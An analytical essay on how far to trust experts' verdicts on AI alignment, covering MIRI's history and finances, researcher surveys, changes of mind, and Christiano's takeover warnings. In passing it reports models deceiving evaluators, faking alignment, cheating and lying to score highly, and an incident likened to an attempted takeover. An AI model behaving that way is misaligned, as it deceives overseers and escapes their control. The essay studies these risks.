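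Lichtenberg also cites research on cascades, in which people adopt a belief because they see others adopting it. A post can start a cascade by chance, and a true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one. The number of views a post gets should therefore barely affect how much a reader trusts its claim. Many people probably treated the count as evidence, though a reader who saw Coxon's post shared by fifty friends had still heard from only one former employee.

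But the attention brought out better evidence. Hubinger replied the day after Coxon's post, and might not otherwise have told the public that Anthropic had no plan. He knew more about alignment than Coxon did and, unlike Coxon, still had a job at the company to lose.

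## Do MIRI's starting assumptions and need for funds explain its pessimism?

MIRI has no share price to protect, and its verdict is much gloomier than Leike's or Hubinger's. Its staff may be right, but they could also have reached this verdict because their starting assumptions make an optimistic conclusion unlikely, or because alarm attracts donors.

### From building AI to trying to stop it

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. MIRI explains in a January 2024 strategy update that this plan assumed a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that the assumption was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to the alignment problem in about 2003.

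From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on the theory of how an ideal reasoner would think and decide, and in 2017 it turned to a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2022, towards the end of that search, Yudkowsky published the "Death With Dignity" post and *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster.

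MIRI moved to advocacy in 2023. After ChatGPT's release, officials and the public took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to stop.

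Yudkowsky and Soares then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller in 2025. Its central claim, which MIRI (2025) quotes in full, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Scher attached the same two conditions when he told TVW that building superintelligence would go "catastrophically wrong". During 2026 MIRI also published policy memos, started a news channel called AI StopWatch and gave away 1,000 copies of the book.

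This history is some evidence of good faith. MIRI abandoned its founding belief and later, against its interests, told the donors who had paid for its main research programme that the programme hadn't worked.

MIRI's failure to find a solution is much weaker evidence that alignment is out of reach. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, says that he and the book's authors are pessimistic because they spent years looking for solutions and found none. But MIRI could also have failed because it chose a poor approach. If its programme had, say, a 95 per cent chance of failing if nobody can solve alignment in time and an 80 per cent chance if somebody else can, the failure has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. A commenter on the 2024 update made a similar point. He guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar backgrounds,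 and compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether.

### The assumptions behind the verdict

MIRI does not think that alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He doesn't demand perfection either, and says he would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. His verdict is about pace, and it depends on three assumptions:

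- **Methods that work on weak systems fail on much stronger ones.** Developers have to train a system where its mistakes can't kill everyone, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where they can. Yudkowsky expects greater intelligence to bring new problems and revive old ones that developers thought they had fixed.
- **The first critical attempt must succeed.** Engineers normally learn from collapsed bridges and exploded rockets. A misaligned system powerful enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.
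- **Progress without deep understanding counts for little.** MIRI thinks most alignment researchers work on topics beside the core difficulties, or in ways that assume those difficulties away.

These assumptions support one another. Having only one attempt would be much less frightening if labs could practise on weaker systems and trust the lessons. Yudkowsky also thinks time is short, because he expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first.

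His example of a problem that appears late is a system that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He treats this problem as roughly typical, and argues that around half of the problems of superintelligence would therefore appear even later. Researchers could try to produce those later problems early and study them, as Hubinger does with his deliberately misaligned models, but they would have to guess correctly what the problems will be.

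Researchers have already reported models trying to deceive evaluators, long before superintelligence. This helps because they can now study a simple form of the behaviour. But if Yudkowsky's argument is right, it also means about half the problems may still be to come, and test results will become harder to trust.

### Why good behaviour hardly moves MIRI

Harms believes that no existing AI is aligned, and that most models merely look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. He says he would not believe that language models were aligned even if tests turned up no misbehaviour and "everything seemed fine".

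A likelihood ratio shows how someone could reason like this without being careless. Suppose a new model passes a demanding set of safety tests. With invented numbers, a person with MIRI's assumptions might expect this with probability 0.95 if today's methods will also work on superintelligence, and 0.9 if they won't, because a weak model would probably behave well either way. The ratio is about 1.06. Someone who thinks that bad methods show their faults early might use 0.9 and 0.3 instead, for a ratio of 3.

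| Listener | Ratio | Belief that today's methods will work | After one good result | After five independent good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has MIRI's assumptions, very pessimistic | 1.06 | 5% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Has MIRI's assumptions, less pessimistic | 1.06 | 30% | 31% | 36% |
| Expects early faults, very pessimistic | 3 | 5% | 14% | 93% |
| Expects early faults, less pessimistic | 3 | 30% | 56% | 99% |

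MIRI's assumptions about when faults appear matter far more than how pessimistic it was at the start. After five good results, a listener who began 5 per cent confident of success but expects faults to appear early would be 93 per cent confident, and much more hopeful than one who began at 30 per cent with MIRI's assumptions. The 93 per cent figure is too high, since the same few companies run similar tests on similar models and their results are not independent, but the gap between the two listeners would still be large after correcting for this.

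Critics think MIRI has made itself too hard to persuade, and some say that nothing could count against its view. The commenter who mentioned the ether worried that MIRI was "over-anchoring" on its own concepts and then concluding that further work was doomed. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who reviewed the book, argues that training rewards AI models for doing things we like, and that the models so far are nice and friendly.

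His probabilities, which Harms sets out, are a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment, a 70 per cent chance that better methods succeed if it doesn't, and a 20 per cent chance that even misaligned superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity. If people build superintelligence and nobody shuts it down, these figures imply about a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who gave each alignment step a 5 per cent chance of success, and changed nothing else, would get 72 per cent. Harms objects that people can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps. But this calculation has only three, and the two alignment steps account for nearly all of the disagreement.

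MIRI replies that current models don't test the hard part of alignment. The argument is sound if its assumptions are right. An employer who lends a new clerk £20 and gets it back every time learns little about whether the clerk would steal £1 million, because a patient thief would return the £20 too.

The argument does limit how MIRI can use bad behaviour as evidence. Harms points to the antisocial behaviour of several chatbots, including Grok and Sydney, an early one from Microsoft. On the pessimist's numbers above, a test fails with probability 0.05 if today's methods will work and 0.1 if they won't, so a failure counts against the methods by a ratio of 2. Good news can therefore be very weak evidence while bad news matters, provided that bad news is rare. But Harms says there is "a bunch of" misbehaviour. Suppose he expects to see it 70 per cent of the time if the methods will fail and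 30 per cent if they will work. Its absence would then be evidence that they will work, with a ratio of about 2.3.

Harms could accept this and still hold his view. A ratio of 2.3 would raise a listener's probability from 5 per cent to only 11 per cent, so he would be right to say that he still didn't believe it, and wrong only if he didn't raise his estimate at all.

MIRI has also described what would change its mind. It wants AI development to halt until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, have "drastically changed". An explanation of how AI models work that let researchers predict their behaviour in new situations would presumably count as such a change. Labs mostly publish audit scores instead, which MIRI considers nearly irrelevant.

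Outsiders can therefore learn little about recent progress from MIRI's continued pessimism. Its staff would probably have said much the same in 2026 whether the audits since 2022 had gone well or badly. Its verdict is useful mainly for directing readers to an argument, and those who find the argument's assumptions convincing should be worried because of them.

One reader of the 2024 update feared that a few years of apparent progress, real or not, would destroy MIRI's credibility. Another answered that if MIRI turned out to be wrong about how hard real progress is, people should trust it less on other subjects, and someone replying for MIRI agreed. This is a fair standard, but MIRI's critics and staff would first have to agree on what counts as real progress.

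### Who joins MIRI

MIRI describes itself as a place for people who "share a loose set of intuitions" about the challenge of smarter-than-human AI. Someone who finds *AGI Ruin* unconvincing is unlikely to apply. If everyone at MIRI is pessimistic, this may show only that the organisation attracts pessimists.

A commenter on MIRI's update at the Effective Altruism Forum supposed that MIRI had recruited its staff partly for their optimism about solving alignment. This is plausible for the years before 2020, when people who thought the problem was hopeless had little reason to take a job trying to solve it. MIRI now hires people to warn the public and to help governments halt the development of superintelligence, so it probably selects for pessimism more strongly than it used to.

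MIRI's staff do not agree about everything. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median estimate was that human-level AI would arrive in nine years, but one researcher expected it to take 52. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength, but she did not question the danger.

The best numbers on how views differ between organisations are old. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them replied, a response rate of 38 per cent. He described his method in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. The recipients were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the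 future would be drastically worse than it could have been because of:

1. too little technical research on AI safety;
2. AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

| Respondents | Number | Too little research: mean (median) | AI not doing as intended: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% (80%) | 80% (70%) |
| Other named organisations | 22 | 19% (10%) | 28% (26%) |
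| No affiliation given | 17 | Not reported | 45% (35%) |
| Everyone | 44 | 30% (20%) | 40% (30%) |

The gap between MIRI and the rest is very large, but the MIRI figures come from only five of the 17 colleagues Bensinger sent the survey to. If the other 12 had averaged 30 per cent on the question about AI not doing as intended, MIRI's mean would have been about 45 per cent instead of 80. Some of those 12 may have replied without naming their employer.

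MIRI did not create the concern in the rest of the sample. Without its five known respondents, the overall mean for that question falls only from 40 to 35 per cent. Scher can also fairly cite outsiders, as he did when he told TVW that the median AI researcher sees something like a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. That median is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not support the near-certainty in the title of MIRI's book.

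The way researchers conduct such surveys also affects the answers. The comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results* include figures from a parallel survey of 75 people, whose answers had a mean of 23 per cent and a median of 10. Those figures should have been higher than Bensinger's, because the parallel survey covered every kind of AI catastrophe, including deliberate misuse. Of the 43 people who named an employer, only one was from MIRI. The parallel survey was also multiple choice, with 14 options below 10 per cent and two above 90, which may have made low answers look normal. Bensinger's respondents may have known that he was worried and wanted to agree with him.

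Neither survey can show why MIRI's staff differ from other researchers. They may have been pessimistic before they arrived, learned pessimism from their colleagues, or understood the problem better. Surveying people before they joined and again two years later could separate the first explanation from the other two. Until someone runs such a survey, agreement among five people at MIRI should count for little more than one person's view, because it comes from assumptions they share.

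Selection also affects which estimates the public hears from people outside MIRI. Bensinger suggested that people who give a low probability sound like sober scientists, while those who give a high probability risk sounding like a "doomsday-prophet crackpot". Another commenter remembered feeling odd about answering 65 per cent, even anonymously, when he expected well-regarded colleagues to say 10. If many people feel this way, published estimates from outside MIRI may be too low.

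### Does the money explain it?

MIRI's need for money doesn't seem to explain its pessimism. If it did, MIRI should have made its bleakest statements when it was short of money, alongside appeals for more, but its accounts show nearly the reverse.

| When | What MIRI said about alignment | Its finances |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Its main research programme has "largely failed" | Spending peaked that year at $7.7 million |
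| 2022 | "Death With Dignity" and *AGI Ruin* | Lowest spending of 2019–2024, at $5.4 million; no fundraiser |
| December 2024 | Research has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster | $16 million in reserves; dropped a planned fundraiser |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone | Expected $10 million in reserves; sought $6 million and raised $3.4 million |
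| Early 2026 | No change | Received $12.9 million from two donors |

MIRI called the 2025 campaign its first fundraiser in six years, which matches its earlier statement that it had not run a formal one since 2019 (MIRI, 2024). It still took and sought money in the meantime. In the 2024 post, it invited donations and credited its comfortable position to major gifts in 2020 and 2021. According to doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $2.1 million in 2019 and added $7.7 million in April 2020. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a gift worth several million dollars in 2021.

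Buterin gave after Soares had admitted that the research had failed, so the admission did not deter every large donor. Even so, MIRI wrote its gloomiest texts in the year it spent least, with those gifts in the bank, and did not run another fundraiser for more than three years. It was also already working on the book in December 2024, when it had reserves for just over two years. Most of these figures come from MIRI, but American charities have to file public accounts, so misstating them would be risky.

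If MIRI was building a reputation for alarm in order to raise money later, the plan was long and risky. In 2024 MIRI said it didn't know whether the people who had funded its research in 2019 would also fund communications and policy work. It thought the new message might be easier to fund, because the argument was simpler and the public more receptive, but also that it might be harder, in which case MIRI would have to scale back drastically.

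### Does despair bring in donations?

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a matching grant of $1.6 million. The total was 57 per cent of the $6 million target, but the fundraiser was still the largest in MIRI's history. Over two thirds of the donors' money arrived in the last week of the year, when they rallied to secure the whole matching grant.

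The book had been a bestseller, and millions of people had seen interviews with its authors. Yet the 195 new donors gave only about $0.7 million, which was 38 per cent of the $1.8 million and less than a tenth of what MIRI spent in 2025. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned. Frightening the public was therefore a poor way to raise money, at least in the first few months. MIRI notes, however, that cryptocurrency prices were down and that donors who hold cryptocurrency have often given it generous amounts in boom years.

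In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI says that its reserves have roughly tripled. The new money and the $10 million it had expected to hold total about $26 million, enough for more than three years at its planned spending of $8 million a year. Moskovitz, the anonymous donor and the matching fund supplied almost nine tenths of the new money. If MIRI adjusts its message to please anyone, it has more reason to please a few wealthy people who follow AI closely than to please the public.

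Complete despair probably puts people off. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish called Yudkowsky's 2022 framing "demotivating and depressing". Few donors would fund a campaign that its own leaders thought was bound to fail. By its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI told readers that the default outcome was lethal but the situation was "not hopeless", because humanity could still slow or halt AI development.

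That message suits a fundraiser better, but MIRI had already explained its new hope in the January 2024 update, nearly two years before the campaign. That timing counts against the suspicion that MIRI became hopeful because it needed money. MIRI had become more hopeful about governments but remained as gloomy as ever about alignment research.

Money therefore doesn't explain well how MIRI became pessimistic, but it could make the pessimism harder to give up. In 2019 MIRI could have announced a breakthrough in alignment as good news to its donors. Now most of its staff work on communications, policy and governance, and its largest recent gifts came after it had made the case for stopping superintelligence. If its leaders decided that alignment was on track, most of that work would lose its purpose. They might be brave enough to say so, as they were in 2020, but they would probably take longer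 to notice.

### Groups that need the problem to be unsolved and tractable

Most safety nonprofits face a different pressure. A group that applies for a grant to do alignment research has to persuade the funder that the problem is unsolved and that more research would help. The group would struggle to get funding if it said that labs had the problem under control or that no research could succeed in time.

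So when such a group says that alignment is "hard but tractable", listeners learn very little. Suppose its staff would say this 90 per cent of the time if alignment is tractable and 80 per cent of the time if it isn't. A listener who gave tractability a 30 per cent chance should raise that to about 33 per cent. The staff can be entirely sincere, as can safety staff at the labs who say the same thing. One commenter on the 2021 survey, who had done some AI-related work and expected to do more, acknowledged that higher estimates of the risk made that work seem more important.

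Small groups risk more by giving an unwelcome verdict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI safety research nonprofit, was seeking $400,000 to expand in 2026 while keeping its target of 12 months of reserves. MIRI aims for at least two years. If a group with a year's reserves tells its funders that their favourite research agenda has failed, it may have to close before it can find new funders.

METR and Redwood took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, which removed an obvious reason to go easy on the company. They still depend on people who think AI is dangerous enough to need watching, and a year without incidents would make it harder for them to raise money. Their transcripts and counts therefore deserve more trust than their general remarks about how worrying the situation is.

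These groups' most informative statements would be the ones that cost them funding, such as an announcement that a line of research had failed or that labs no longer needed outside help with it. Funders could make such statements more likely by promising to pay a group's staff for another year or two if the group concludes that its work should stop.

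## Do people with less at stake reach the same verdict?

A university researcher who works on image recognition has no shares in a frontier lab, no alignment team to defend and no donors to keep. She still has something at stake, because optimism about AI attracts research funding and fear of it may lead to new rules. But her interests are weaker than Amodei's or MIRI's and on the whole favour reassurance, so self-interest would be a poor explanation for alarm from researchers like her. However, they usually know less about alignment than Amodei or MIRI do.

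### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a 10 per cent response rate, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

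| Subject of the question | Answers in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Mean 18.3%, median 10% |
| Priority of AI safety research | 72% wanted more or much more |
| Speed of AI development that would make them most optimistic about the next five years | 34% faster, 29% the current speed, 34% slower |
| Powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% substantially or extremely concerned |
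| AI making false information easier to spread | 83% substantially or extremely concerned |

The extinction question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Scher therefore overstated the result when he told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone.

The median answer to this question doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 in 2024, but the mean rose much less, from the 16.2 per cent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023 to 18.3. People like round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few answers change. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents said 10 or more, and the median would have been below 10 if about 15 of them had said 5 instead. AI Impacts also draws up a new list of authors for each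 round, so some of the change may come from different people answering.

The answers vary widely, with a quarter of respondents putting the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter at 25 per cent or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to trust. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored his post.) He is right that nobody should treat 10 per cent as the considered opinion of a profession. But the spread rules out the claim that only a few people with something to sell are worried. One of his readers pointed out that a 2 per cent chance of extinction calls for much the same response as a 17 per cent chance.

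### Who answered, and how much they knew

Nine in ten of the researchers never replied, and those who did may have been unusually worried. Self-selection can have a large effect. People who chose to attend a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent on a question adapted from the AI Impacts one, before the event began. The wording was slightly different and they answered more than two years after the researchers, but most of the large gap between their answers and the researchers' probably comes from who chose to attend.

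Grace defends her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mainly with evidence from the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. Only about one in ten said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

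If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 34 per cent of the people invited, compared with 51 per cent of those who replied. For their share of the people invited to be as low as 10 per cent, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply. That seems implausible because the invitation didn't mention risk.

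Grace's best evidence that the worriers did not produce the headline figure comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject. They had at most discussed smarter-than-human machines a few times, yet their median in 2023 was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. This also makes the survey harder to treat as expert testimony, because many of the answers may owe little to careful thought. Respondents who answered "5 per cent" may often have meant only that they thought a disaster unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

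The wording of some questions also changed the answers a great deal. On average, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. These are nearly the same event, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Answers about extinction varied less, with a median of 5 or 10 per cent for every version of the question in 2023.

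In another study that Portfolio describes, more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. Both results can be true, since someone can see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still think more often about fake videos. AI Impacts gives a response rate of only 4 per cent for what appears to be the same study, though it has an interest in criticising a rival.

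AI Impacts also has a stake because it belongs to the AI safety community, and some respondents recognise its name. Grace says funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please donors. Even if so, drug trials suggest that sponsors exert most of their influence through the choice of questions. AI Impacts reduces this problem by testing several wordings and publishing the results for each.

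### Why the surveys say little about pace

None of the answers in the table is a verdict on pace. The nearest is the 72 per cent who wanted more safety research. That share has grown from the 47 per cent who wanted the field to give safety a higher priority in 2016 and the 68 per cent who did in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). But that survey defined safety broadly enough to include making AI systems more robust, and researchers can want more research whether they think alignment is going well or badly.

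If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 38 per cent of respondents wanted more safety research but did not choose slower AI development. They outnumber the respondents who wanted to slow down, and they disagree with Amodei about the remedy.

Alignment isn't these researchers' main worry either. In the 2023 round, 41 per cent called it a very important problem, according to *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*. Specialists should be better judges, but surveys of specialists can also fail to ask about pace. *Expert Survey*, a study of priorities in AI safety and security research, asked 53 experts to rate 105 research areas for importance and tractability (how solvable the problems are), neither of which measures how fast the work is progressing.

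Another limitation is that the researchers answered AI Impacts in December 2024, before the bad behaviour that alarmed Leike in 2025, the improved audits that reassured him, and the Hugging Face incident. Frontier labs also publish less now at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list, so it probably heard from too few of the people who see the newest models. This leaves the sample with less money at stake, but also less informed.

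In a more recent poll, from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, and nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In 2024, 34 per cent preferred a slower pace, but the two questions were different, and in a sample of 103, chance alone could move the figure by nine or ten points. The poll therefore can't show whether the summer's incidents changed researchers' minds about speed. Almost half of those polled still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

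Larger expert studies can sound more alarming than they are. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts on 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But a financial loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic, so this 10 per cent measures something very different from the AI Impacts median. The study also used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and normally see a summary of the group's views before they answer again. Some of their agreement may therefore come from the procedure.

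### Schools of thought that drop out

An interview study can miss a whole school of thought even when the interviewer looks for a range of views. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, draws on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer sought people with different opinions and backgrounds and approached several members of MIRI, but none of them was available, and nobody with similar views took part.

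Many of the 17 respondents criticised MIRI. When asked what mistakes the safety community had made, they often mentioned relying too much on theoretical argument and putting people off with extreme views. *Big Picture AI Safety* acknowledges that MIRI had no chance to reply. A reader who skipped that warning could conclude that the field had considered MIRI's position and rejected it.

The missing people would have affected some results more than others. Suppose the 17 had given an average risk of 28 per cent, like the respondents from organisations other than MIRI in Bensinger's 2021 survey. Adding three people at 80 per cent, the MIRI average in that survey, would have raised the mean to about 36 per cent, but the median might hardly have changed. Sceptics were missing too, because everyone the interviewer approached already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously.

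Palisade's interviews with lab employees have the opposite problem, since they probably attracted people who were worried. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%.

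Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of an AI catastrophe, some thought it was low, three gave figures between 60 and 80 per cent, and others said nobody knew enough to estimate it. An average of the figures would leave out this last group, although theirs may be the most defensible answer.

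### A report that many governments can accept

Governments have tried to solve the problem of speakers with a vested interest by commissioning a joint assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its secretariat sits at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and at Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded. These people don't depend on AI sales. But Bengio has campaigned about AI's dangers since 2023, the Security Institute's budget depends partly on AI needing government tests, and many of the governments that support the report also want AI companies to invest in their countries.

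The report summarises existing research, and much of the evidence on how well alignment methods work comes from the labs. A reader who has already considered Anthropic's audits should therefore not count them again when an official report cites them. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the report, but readers cannot safely quote a sentence from it as his personal verdict.

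The need for wide agreement also keeps extreme views out of the published text. Suppose one contributor thinks alignment is hopeless and another thinks it is nearly solved. Both can accept the judgement in the 2024 *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* that no existing technique gives quantitative guarantees of safety, but neither would accept the other's conclusion. The text would look the same if every contributor held a moderate view. The interim report does acknowledge that its contributors disagreed on questions "minor and major", including how to reduce the risks.

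That judgement on safeguards is evidence against the claim that alignment is already solved. It has little bearing on pace, because guarantees could be missing whether researchers are two years or fifty years from finding them. A blunt warning in such a report would deserve far more weight than the same words from one campaigner, because many cautious people would have had a chance to object to it.

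### When a change of mind is good evidence

MIRI would have said much the same about alignment across a wide range of results, so a listener may learn more about the actual results from people who change their minds.

Transformer reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. To justify that change, he would need evidence about 8 to 19 times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't. That is roughly as strong as two or three independent admissions from a lab leader who had something to lose by making them.

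Dalrymple's reasons were that current models are better aligned than he had expected and that weaker, trusted models may be able to supervise stronger ones. He works for a public agency, not a lab, and funds research on AI safety, so he had little to gain by announcing that the danger had shrunk. His statement is good evidence that something surprised him. People whom the same models had already reassured should change their views less than he did, because they already know part of what he is telling them.

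A change of mind means less if anyone could have predicted it. A forecaster who says 45 per cent today but is sure he will say 6 per cent next year ought to say 6 now. If he sees an even chance that good news will lower his estimate to 6, then bad news must be able to raise it to 84, because the two have to average 45. So the most trustworthy people are those who have moved in both directions. Leike grew more worried early in 2025 and less worried later, and Hubinger lowered one of his estimates before speaking more bleakly in September 2026.

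Friends and colleagues can also change a person's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher becomes more relaxed about AI with probability 0.6 if alignment is on track and 0.2 if it is behind. His change of mind then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a listener's belief that alignment is on track from 30 to 56 per cent. Now suppose optimism becomes fashionable among his friends, which gives him a 0.5 chance of relaxing when he would otherwise have stayed worried. The probabilities become 0.8 and 0.6, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the listener's belief should rise only to about 36 per cent.

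Both kinds of change are hard to tell apart from outside, but people following a mood tend to change their views when their friends do, in the direction their friends approve of, and to be vague about what changed. Garriga-Alonso left safety work in December 2025, a month before Dalrymple's revision and Leike's hopeful post. The close timing could mean they were following a mood, but all three had also just seen a new generation of better-behaved models.

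Their reasons differ, which makes fashion a less likely explanation. Garriga-Alonso relies on economics as well as on the models' behaviour. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because new models cost so much and improve so smoothly that none will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood, where Garriga-Alonso used to work, has looked at similar evidence and is still worried. He thinks some oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but says that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

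People with no money at stake can still be influenced by their social circle. The three most pessimistic people in the Swedish poll were all mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. They may have reached their views separately, but readers should hesitate before counting those views as three independent opinions.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano became more alarmed in 2026. In September, within days of Coxon's resignation, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, which Geoffrey Hinton hosts, and began by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He also saw meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months.

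The two statements are close, so the lectures mostly made Christiano's September warning more specific. He said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real probability was much lower, but thought it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic government action. Others can easily lose the condition when they repeat the estimate. Introducing the lectures, the podcast host Rob Wiblin put the risk at "perhaps as high as 50%" without significant extra precautions, which sounds more like the present course. Christiano said he had no quantitative model behind any number.

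He has more positions at stake than most independent experts:

| Position | How it might affect his verdict |
|---|---|
| Leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan | The plan matters more if today's methods fail |
| Sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee | Alarm could embarrass OpenAI, or give the committee more influence |
| Co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences | Doubts about current training reflect badly on a technique he helped create |
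| Advises the US government's main AI agency, where he was head of safety until 2026 | Alarm supports a larger role for government |

These interests could bias him in either direction. His least self-serving claim is that current training produces models that try to score highly and increasingly cheat and lie to do so. He adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He is criticising a family of methods that made his reputation, but the criticism also makes his backup plan look more necessary.

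Christiano says the previous three to six months were extremely alarming to people who followed the field closely. That period includes the Hugging Face incident, which he thinks followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take full control. For listeners who have already taken the incident into account, only his interpretation of it is new.

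He thinks the world should probably slow down now, and he belongs to the committee that governs safety practices across OpenAI. He would risk much more than he does in the lectures if he pressed the company to delay a model and said so publicly. He could lose his seat and his influence there, and his colleagues on the board could contradict him.

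## Which claims can be checked later?

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also warned that AI agents beyond human control might try to topple a government as soon as 2027, and might succeed. If no agents have tried by 2028, he won't have been wrong, because he gave the earliest date he worries about but no latest one.

To build the kind of track record that Goldman recommends checking, a speaker has to make resolvable claims. A resolvable claim has a date and a test on which people who disagree could accept the result. In practice it needs:

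- a date by which the answer is due;
- a measure, meaning something that people can observe or count;
- a threshold that separates "right" from "wrong";
- a judge other than the speaker.

### Turning a verdict into a test

"Alignment is falling behind" has none of these. Someone who believes it could make it resolvable in stages.

| What the speaker adds | How the claim now reads |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Alignment is falling behind. |
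| A measure | Labs' monitoring systems are getting worse at catching the labs' own newest models when those models hide bad behaviour. |
| A threshold | The share of planted cases that the monitoring catches is falling by at least 10 percentage points a year. |
| A date | It will fall by at least 10 points between December 2026 and December 2027. |
| A judge | An outside evaluator will run the same test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on both dates, and will find such a fall at two or more of them. |

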